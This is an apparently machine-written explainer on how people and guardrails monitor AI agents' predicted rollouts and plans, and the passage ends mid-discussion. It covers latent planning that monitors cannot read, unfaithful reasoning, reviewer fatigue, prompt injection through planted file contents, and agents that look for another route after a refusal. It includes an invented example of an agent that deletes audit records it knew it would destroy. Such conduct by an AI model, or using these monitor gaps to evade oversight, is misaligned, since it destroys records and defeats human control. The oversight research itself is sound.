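# Monitoring an AI agent's imagined rollouts: natural-language reasoning versus latent planning

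## What an imagined rollout is and where a monitor can read it

An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states and actions that an artificial agent predicts before it acts. Robots, game-playing programs and software assistants that run on language models can all use rollouts to compare courses of action. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's reasoning, predictions or actions and flags or blocks what looks harmful. By reading a rollout, a monitor can stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out. How much the monitor can learn from a rollout depends heavily on its form. Some agents predict in ordinary sentences, while others use latent states, which are vectors of numbers inside a neural network that represent situations but have no built-in human-readable meaning.

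In an invented example, an operator tells an agent with access to a company's server to free 30 gigabytes of disk space, and the agent considers deleting a 40-gigabyte log directory. Deleting it would free enough space, and nothing would visibly break. But the directory also holds the only copy of the audit records, which show who did what on the machine, and an investigator will ask for them months later. The core of the example comes from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which gives log cleaning, and the untraceable audits that follow, as a case of an action that seems reasonable now but does damage later. A check that looks only at the current screen and the proposed command would probably classify the deletion as routine housekeeping.

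### The planning loop

An agent observes an environment, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action: a(t) = π(s(t)), where s(t) is the state at step t. A world model, W, does a different job. It takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts the next state:

ŝ(t+1) = W(s(t), a(t))

The hat marks a prediction. The survey *World Models* (2026) counts this dependence on the action among the properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. A weather forecast is not a world model in this sense because it does not depend on what its reader does. W lets the agent compare the futures that would follow from actions it has not taken.

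To look further ahead, the agent feeds the prediction back in, together with the next action it has in mind:

ŝ(t+2) = W(ŝ(t+1), a(t+1)), and so on up to ŝ(t+H)

H is the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. W starts from an observation, but from the second step on it works from its own output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can accumulate over these steps. They add that a planner searching for the best-looking future tends to find futures whose value the model overestimates.

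The agent then scores the predicted future. It may add up predicted rewards, with later ones counting for less: r̂(t+1) + γr̂(t+2) + γ²r̂(t+3) and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Or it may score only the final predicted state, as *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does. Finally, it picks an action. In a common method, which *WM-Quant* (2026) calls model-predictive control, the planner samples many action sequences, rolls each one out, keeps the few with the best scores and samples again near those. After acting, the agent can observe again and replan.

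Suppose the agent on the server compares two plans. Plan A deletes the log directory and frees 40 gigabytes. Plan B empties a package cache (18 gigabytes) and then removes old build files (15 gigabytes), freeing 33 in total. If the score is simply gigabytes freed, plan A wins even if W correctly predicts that the audit records will vanish, because the score doesn't include lost records. Subtracting 100 points for lost records lowers plan A's score to −60. Chen and colleagues make the general point that predicting a risk is a different task from predicting a state, and needs explicit rules about which outcomes are acceptable. A monitor reading the rollout may therefore find a harm that isn't included in the planner's score.

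An agent may make a decision without producing a rollout for a monitor to read. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model, where the agent queries W before each choice, from learning in imagination, where developers use simulated trajectories to train a policy in advance. The finished policy may never call the world model again. It keeps any habits and biases it learned from those trajectories, but it may delete a directory without producing a forecast that anyone could inspect. In model-mediated evaluation, another use they describe, the world model forecasts the consequences of another system's behaviour but issues no actions. A predictive guardrail similarly predicts the consequences of a proposed action, then uses the prediction to warn, revise or block.

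### Tokens, layers and the chain of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a further computation transforms the result. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations and one run through the stack a forward pass. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Later passes can use the activations of earlier positions, but only the written token carries information from the late layers back to the early ones (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). This limits the network's serial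 depth, which is the number of computing steps that can follow one another without any text in between.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares this text to scratch paper, because once an intermediate result is written down, the next step can use it. Users first got ordinary models to do this by prompting them, but reasoning models are trained differently. According to Korbak and colleagues, developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded, so training changes the text only insofar as it helps the model reach rewarded answers. The text may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer itself, including an intent to misbehave. This helps a monitor, but the training doesn't reward accuracy in the chain of thought either, and the text can leave out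 much of the computation that produced the decision.

### Where the prediction sits

The easiest place to read a forecast is a separate written prediction. Here a language model plays the part of W. The prompts in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) hand the model an observation and a proposed action and ask for a single paragraph describing what the agent will observe next. Another prompt in the same paper lets the model choose how far to look ahead, from zero steps to five. Chen and colleagues ask for a more structured record, with fields for changes on the screen, long-term impact, violated policies, an explanation and a risk score. For the log directory, such a record might read:

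> *Immediate change:* the log directory is deleted, which frees 40 GB. *Long-term impact:* the server loses its only audit records, so investigators cannot later trace past activity. *Violated policy:* retention of audit records. *Risk:* 0.8.

This record skips the steps between the deletion and its eventual effect. Chen and colleagues chose that design because they consider long step-by-step rollouts unreliable on changing or hostile screens. The forecast also need not be the agent's own. When a guardrail runs its own world model, the record contains that model's prediction of what the command will do, and the agent may have predicted something else or nothing at all.

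For the agent's own expectations, a monitor can turn to the chain of thought. There the same foresight might turn up as a passing remark:

> The log directory is the biggest item, at 40 GB. Some of it is audit records that nobody could look up afterwards, but the task is only about disk space. The cache route takes two steps. I'll go with the logs.

No field marks the prediction as a prediction. It is half a sentence in what may be many pages of reasoning about file sizes and permissions, and a model that did not need to write it down could have left it out. A monitor has to find the remark and work out what it implies. If it does, it learns that the agent foresaw the loss and went ahead, which the guardrail's record does not contain.

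The remaining place is the network's latent states. In the world models that *WM-Quant* covers, an encoder turns an observation into a vector z(t), another component turns the proposed action into a vector, and a predictor combines them into the next latent state. The goal is commonly a vector too, and the cost is the distance between the predicted state and the goal. The planner can run through thousands of futures in this way without producing a word. For the server, the forecast might look like this:

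> z(t) = (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …) → ẑ(t+1) = (0.29, −0.44, 0.91, …)

The jump in the third number may reflect the loss of the audit records, but nobody can tell by looking at it. Some systems include a decoder that turns latent states back into images or other observations, as the rollout procedure in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) does, while others, such as the game-playing system MuZero, plan without reconstructing observations. The latent state may also omit information a monitor needs. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a fact that safety depends on. For example, a model that learned only to predict free space could give the log directory and a cache of the same size nearly identical vectors. The audit records would then be missing from the forecast, and no decoder could recover them.

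Even without a dedicated world model, a language model may choose its present words or actions based on future outcomes represented only in its activations. We call this latent planning here. It is harder to monitor because nobody has labelled any vector as the predicted state.

A monitor can read more than one of these places. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI described a layered system in October 2026. The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Cases the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they let through, go to an AI reviewer that examines the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use. Frontier training runs and the company's internal coding traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. A probe of this kind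 can flag the log deletion, but it does not produce a sentence about audit records, so the reviewer still depends on text for that.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable, accurate

People often conflate these four properties as "transparency", though a rollout can have any one of them without the other three.

Legibility is a property of the text alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. Suppose the agent writes, falsely, that the log directory contains only temporary files and that nothing depends on them. This reasoning is legible even though it is false and may have played no part in the agent's choice.

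An agent's written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually led to the decision. Suppose the agent writes that it picked the log directory because it was the largest. The directory is the largest, but the agent actually picked it because a file it had opened contained a line, planted by an intruder, asking any reader to erase the logs. The stated reason is clear and factually correct, but it is unfaithful because it misreports what caused the decision.

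Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the available evidence, what an agent is doing or is about to do. Reasoning can be quite unfaithful and still be monitorable. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* reports that some researchers now consider monitorability sufficient and no longer ask for complete faithfulness. For example, the half-sentence about "audit stuff" may omit nearly everything that went into the decision, but a monitor that catches it can still block the command. A monitor given the company's record-keeping rules would flag that phrase, while one without them might overlook it. A good probe could also make an unreadable vector monitorable for one particular kind of harm, so the evidence need not be text.

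Accuracy is how well the forecast matches what happens. For example, an agent might delete logs because it predicts that a nightly backup already holds a copy, when the backup stopped running in March. If the agent states this prediction in plain words and it is the real reason for the deletion, the prediction is both legible and faithful. The monitor then shows what the agent is about to do and why, but the records are still lost unless somebody checks the backup.

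High accuracy can also be misleading when dangerous actions are rare. If 4 of 100 proposed actions would destroy something, a world model that labels every action safe is right 96% of the time but catches none of the four. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real predictors, which had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many risks. They also use the term "decision faithfulness" for whether an agent's choice depends on the content of a prediction it receives, which is different from the faithfulness of a chain of thought. An agent that receives a correct warning about the audit records and deletes the directory anyway fails this test, even if it explains its decision honestly.

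## How people check predicted trajectories and plans before execution

In research on robots and game-playing agents, people have labelled imagined trajectories during training so that the finished agent avoids what they marked as unsafe. Users of language-model agents more often see a plan or a single command just before it runs, and then approve, change or refuse it. Reviewing a plan is harder because it usually lists only actions, so the reviewer must predict the outcomes that an imagined trajectory would show.

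### Labelling imagined trajectories

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to enter a dangerous state to find out that it is dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a way around this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It has three steps:

1. An agent explores with random actions, and the developers train a world model on what happened. The model can generate new trajectories and estimate how likely any given trajectory is.
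2. Software uses the world model to compose hypothetical trajectories. A user labels each transition in them as good, neutral or unsafe, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
3. The agent starts work, using model-predictive control. It takes predicted states from the world model and scores from the reward model.

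Each label the user gives changes the reward model, which then scores every plan the agent considers. The user never approves or blocks individual actions, and the method doesn't require anyone to review the plans once the agent is running.

Labelling takes time, so the software tries to show the user trajectories worth labelling. It searches for

τ(query) = argmax over τ of [J(τ) + λ log p(τ)]

where J(τ) estimates how informative the labels would be, p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One favours trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Another favours high predicted reward, to expose cases where the model rewards something the user does not want (known as reward hacking). A third favours low predicted reward, because unsafe examples are otherwise scarce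 in the training data, and the last favours trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled. On the server from the previous section, a search for high reward would turn up the deletion of the log directory, since it frees the most space. The user could mark it as unsafe before the agent had ever touched the machine, provided the trajectory showed the audit records disappearing.

In the 2019 experiments, the "users" were programs that knew the correct labels. One task was to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training but close to it in the test. Methods that collected labels only on real trajectories never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. Reddy and colleagues had arranged the map so that ordinary experience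 would miss the trap. The result therefore shows that the method can work, but the size of the gap is little guide to other tasks. The agent may also enter unsafe states during the random exploration in step 1, a risk that they propose to spread over many later tasks.

The experiments also showed that the best value of λ depends on the task. On the map, the software could reach the trap only when its trajectories did not have to be realistic. In a car-racing game, trajectories that strictly followed the world model worked best, since people would find unrealistic images hard to interpret and label.

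*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the procedure with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena. In one version, the arena had open edges the agent could fall off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering through the arena to give the world model examples of safe exploration. Judging the imagined futures took only 10 hours. Contractors watched short predicted video clips and drew a curve under each, rating every moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good).

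At the open edges, ReQueST produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard learning algorithm, and all of its falls during training were contractors' mistakes. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The standard agent ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. The richer feedback helped, since agents trained with the simpler good, neutral and unsafe labels barely managed one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very little to learn from.

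Both studies depend on a good world model, because people can judge only the future it shows them. If the predicted video omits the edge of the arena, a contractor will rate a fatal step highly. Rahtz and colleagues note that people need high-quality rollouts to give meaningful feedback, and they found that the agent's performance declined gradually with less training data. They also assume that people can recognise unsafe states. They consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but doubt it will hold for future systems, which may tamper with their own reward in ways nobody can spot.

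They did not establish how well the method would work on a real robot. Attention has since moved to software agents that plan in words. Mostly models, rather than people, now read these agents' predicted outcomes, as in Chen and colleagues' SafePred. People still review the agents, but they usually read a plan or a command rather than a predicted outcome.

### Approving a plan

Products differ in how they let people check an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of oversight in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Other products ask for approval once per plan or once per session. According to *Reframing LLM Agent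 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval of single commands is most common, and the prompt typically shows the raw command on one line.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested what people gain from reviewing a plan before execution. Their 248 online participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, on six simulated errands such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Three of the six initial plans were flawed. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before execution, and the others could not change the plan. Independently of this, about half supervised the execution. For each proposed action, they could click "Proceed", send feedback to get a new proposal, or specify the action themselves.

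All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Of those who could not edit the plan, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgement on any task, and on one it made it worse.

The currency task shows how a plan can mislead a careful reader. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped the other transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet only 10% to 13% of participants who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who could not edit.

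Editing also damaged correct plans. In an alarm-setting task with a correct plan, 95% and 89% of runs succeeded in the two groups without editing, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups with it. Supervising the execution helped in one case, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, an error nobody could have caught by reading the plan. Supervision raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. People who took part in both stages also had a higher mental workload.

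These were paid participants with no money of their own at stake, and people may read more carefully when the task is their own. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report why users rejected the plans, and the 39% could include developers who wanted a different design as well as those who noticed a danger.

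### Why a plan is not a forecast

A plan leaves out the predicted states that an imagined rollout contains, so the reviewer has to predict them mentally, as a world model would.

Suppose the agent on the server presents this plan:

> 1. Find the largest directories. 2. Delete old logs. 3. Confirm that 30 GB is free.

The plan is short, clear and relevant to the task. A reviewer who knows that the audit records are stored among the old logs would stop it at step 2. Other reviewers would probably approve it, correctly believing that it achieves its stated goal. A forecast could include the fact they are missing, which is that the server will lose its only audit records.

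Prompts to approve a command have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

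*The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report by Passi and Singh, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap": an agent can go wrong when it turns the user's goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. They argue that users hand over discretion as well as labour, since the agent decides how to do the job. In a computational biology laboratory they observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers passed the laboratory's automatic test, and the team found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. Correctly predicting the output would not have revealed the error, because the error was in how the agent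 produced it.

Some harms become visible only when a reviewer connects several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable.

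One study tested what a reviewer needs to see by showing 80 volunteers different approval screens, with 20 people per version. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
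| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the consequence statement showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the planned action with the instruction.

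Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last version had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Every statement in the study was correct, which may not be true of a real forecast, and people still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

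### Attention, volume and expertise

A developer working with a coding agent may face hundreds of permission prompts, compared with the twelve decisions volunteers make in a short study, and a warning works only if the developer is still reading them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

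Anthropic had an interest in these figures because it published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. Both points are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but they less easily explain the decline over a session, which fits other findings. In the file reports mentioned above, 80 cases involved users who had switched prompts off altogether, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and should not count as evidence of growing trust.

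*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a sensible use of attention for mistakes they can undo, but it does little to prevent a deletion, which may finish before anyone has time to interrupt.

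Showing people more information also gives them more work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have required reading 7,230 words. Live supervision adds time pressure. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were shown side by side. Oversight helped them avoid some manipulation, but they also became less aware of the manipulative designs.

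Reviewers can read everything and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the available checks, and in others the defect caused a visible failure. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the other defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic tests that could not reveal the fault or misread evidence that did. They could at least run finished code, whereas someone reviewing a plan has to judge it before it is executed.

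### Plans that change, and what to review

An agent may not carry out the plan that the user approved. Passi and Singh point out that agents often revise their plans as they meet errors and new information. The agent on the server might get approval to empty the package cache, find that this frees only 18 gigabytes, and move on to deleting the logs. A refusal can also change the plan, since *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If the user blocks the deletion, the agent may propose a command that empties the log files instead. Rules written in advance do not fully solve this problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission that made sense when the user set it may not fit a later situation.

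One remedy is to tie approval to the exact action. In Hossain and colleagues' system, an approval covers only the tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and the system checks again if any change. The same rule could apply to a whole plan, with a new review whenever the agent adds a step or departs from one. But an agent that replans often would then request many reviews, and the figures from long sessions suggest that people would soon stop reading the requests.

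For this reason, several proposals reserve human review for steps that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan, then asking for confirmation only when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope of the task. For low-risk browsing, a log and a later check could be enough. The paper also advises developers to make more steps reversible, for example by having the agent write drafts, do dry runs or move files to a recycle bin. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. For the log directory, moving the files elsewhere for a month would preserve the audit records even if the reviewer had overlooked them, but it would free no space if the new folder were on the same disk.

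Anthropic replaced routine prompts with auto mode, a classifier that looks for irreversible or destructive actions and for actions aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

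Sorting actions this way determines when to involve a person, but it doesn't tell that person what will happen. A rule about irreversible steps would probably send the log deletion to a reviewer. If the prompt reads only "delete old logs, 40 GB", the reviewer can't tell from it that the audit records would be lost. A person or a model has to predict that loss and include it in the prompt.

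## How predictive guardrails use written forecasts, and whether they help

When a plan or command doesn't include a forecast of its effects, a language model can write one, acting as a text world model. Developers first used text world models to help agents complete tasks. Predictive guardrails use them to stop harmful actions, but the evidence that this works is mixed. The forecasts miss many risks, and agents often use correct forecasts poorly.

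### Language models as world models

Many web agents choose each action from the current page without looking ahead. An agent can look ahead with tree search, trying several routes on the real site and going back when one fails. But some steps, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, which explores routes in text instead of on the real site.

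At each step, a language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of what would change on the page. A further prompt rates the imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the software averages several such ratings. The agent then carries out the action with the best score, observes the real page and starts again:

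a(t) = argmax over a of score(sim(o(t), a))

Here o(t) is the page the agent sees and sim(o(t), a) is the predicted outcome of action a. In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It clicked "Electronics" because that action's predicted outcome scored highest, at 0.8.

With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that did not look ahead. On test sites where tree search was possible, it completed 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent without planning and 26.2% for one that used tree search. WebDreamer took about a quarter as long as tree search.

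Gu and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts caused the improvement. When they scored each action without a predicted outcome, most of the improvement disappeared. The quality of the predictor mattered too. When a small, general-purpose model wrote the forecasts, the agent did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks than it did without planning. After the researchers trained that model on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their effects, its results came close to GPT-4o's.

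Forecasts could also be images or latent states. In *SimuRA*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) object to building a separate agent for each task and propose one general architecture with a language model as its world model. Sailing Lab's page for the project, under the later name *SiRA*, explains that language suits forecasting because language models already learn to predict the next token, so they can predict a next state written in words without training on each new environment. The system summarises a web page in text, then simulates abstract actions rather than specific clicks, which lets it reuse a plan in a different environment.

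LLM360's *SimuRA* (2025) reports improvements of up to 124% in web browsing and describes its system as planning "in the latent space of natural language". The phrase is confusing because the states it plans with are sentences that anyone can read. Guardrails that predict in latent space, such as DreamGuard, produce no sentences for a reviewer to check.

A written summary, like a latent state, can leave out a fact that safety depends on. If the summary of the server lists the log directory only as "old logs, 40 GB", the world model may lack the information that the directory contains audit records.

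### Advice and gates

A guardrail developer has to decide how much power a forecast should have over the agent. Zhao and colleagues compare three settings. Without prediction, the agent's policy π simply chooses an action from the context x(t), which includes the task, the current observation and the history:

a(t) = π(x(t))

When prediction serves as advice, the agent can ask a world model W about its proposed action and then decide again:

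r̂(t,h) = W(x(t), a(t), P; h), then a′(t) = π(x(t), a(t), r̂(t,h))

P is a list of safety rules, and h is how far ahead the forecast extends. The forecast r̂ contains a judgement on whether there is a risk, the rules the model predicts the agent will break, and an explanation. The agent doesn't have to request a forecast, and if it does, it may keep its original action whatever the forecast contains.

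When prediction serves as a gate, software checks the action whether or not the agent wants a forecast:

r̂(t,h) = W(x(t), a(t), P; h), then b(t) = G(r̂(t,h))

G is the gate's rule, and b(t) is its decision to admit the action or send it back. The full procedure is a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts its consequences and compares them with the safety rules.
3. If the gate admits the action, the agent carries it out and observes the result.
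4. If the gate blocks the action, the agent receives feedback and proposes another, which goes back to step 2.
5. The loop also ends if the agent uses up its allowed number of attempts.

The operator must choose what happens when the attempts run out or the forecast request fails. If the gate lets actions through in those cases, it does so with no information about their effects.

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, is a gate of this kind. It calculates a risk score from the rules the world model predicts the agent will break, and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. If every proposed action is blocked, the world model writes guidance for the next attempt, and the agent also revises its overall plan.

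On the server from the earlier sections, the agent first proposes deleting the log directory. The world model writes the forecast shown in the first section, with a risk of 0.8. The threshold in SafePred's worked cases is 0.7, so the gate blocks the deletion. The agent might then receive this feedback:

> Deleting this directory would destroy the server's only audit records. Free the space from the package cache and old build files instead.

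The agent proposes emptying the package cache. The world model predicts that the server can download the packages again, so the gate allows the command. Removing the old build files passes the same check, and the two steps together free enough space. If the agent had proposed emptying the log files without deleting them, the gate would have checked that command as a new action.

This works only if the retention rule is on the list. Chen and colleagues conclude from their analysis of failures that unclear safety rules limit what SafePred can catch, even when it predicts the future state accurately.

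### Results with SafePred

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent built on GPT-4o, with a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, writing the forecasts. On WASP, a set of web tasks with planted malicious instructions, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, probably because the feedback brought it back to the user's request. HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current state and action, reached 92.9% on safety, so most of the safety improvement did not require a forecast.

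Developers build predictive guardrails mainly to catch delayed harm, but the evidence that they do is limited. Of the 100 OS-Harm desktop tasks used to test SafePred, 44 involved long-term risks, such as insecure code or careless handling of passwords. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these 44 tasks without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 with a general safety prompt, but then completed only one of the tasks.

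The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these long-term tasks, but its totals for the whole benchmark and for the short-term tasks imply 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail. The researchers acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and don't represent harm that builds up or appears later.

### A wider test

Zhao and colleagues ran the three settings with four newer models as agents. By default, the same model also wrote the forecasts. They used two environments, HarnessAudit, which has office-style digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks.

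Each cell in the table gives the results without prediction, with advice and with a gate, in that order. The HarnessAudit columns are scores out of 100 for respecting the limits and for completing the task. The IS-Bench columns are percentages of runs. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task and did so safely, according to the benchmark.

| Agent | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success | IS-Bench task success |
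|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

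The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents on HarnessAudit by 3 to 10 points, but three completed less of their work, and GLM-5.3-Flash lost more than 8 points. On the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash, whose safe success rose by almost 13 points. The other three did slightly or clearly worse. Advice had no consistent effect in either environment.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. The content of the forecasts cannot explain that drop, so either the mention of the tool changed the agent's behaviour or results vary this much between runs anyway. The same agent's 1.5-point drop with a gate is therefore weak evidence of harm, while Gemini's large gain is harder to attribute to chance.

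Qwen3.5-27B was also tested with forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With either model's forecasts, advice lowered Qwen's HarnessAudit safety score by about 5 or 6 points, and the gate raised it by about 3 or 4. The pattern was the same when Qwen wrote its own forecasts, so the problem with advice doesn't seem to come from one bad predictor.

Gates also use many more tokens. On HarnessAudit, the average task used about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with a gate, which is 6.3 times the baseline. The household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens with a gate. The system has to send the history and safety rules to the world model for each check, and the agent has to reason again after every blocked action.

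### Looking further ahead

A forecast of several steps can fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets all H steps right is p^H. With p = 0.95 and ten steps:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If errors at each step are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time on single steps gets a ten-step sequence entirely right only about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step sequence about 36% of the time. To get all ten steps right 95% of the time, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each.

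Each prediction builds on the one before, so real errors are not independent, and later steps can be less accurate than the formula suggests. But many mistakes don't affect the decision. A world model might get the layout of a disk-usage report wrong and still correctly predict that the audit records will disappear.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, the agent still did better than without planning, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to imagine useful next actions that were not available on the page it had just predicted. As a result, most imagined routes looked promising, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. This error would be particularly harmful in a guardrail, because a forecast in which the agent always finds a way forward may hide the damage its actions would cause.

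SafePred avoids a chain of step-by-step forecasts by asking for one statement of long-term impact, but this does not make the distant future easier to predict. Zhao and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step forecasts using recorded runs. Seven models were given the beginning of a run and judged whether a particular upcoming action was risky. That action ranged from the next one to the sixth on HarnessAudit, and from the next one to the third on IS-Bench.

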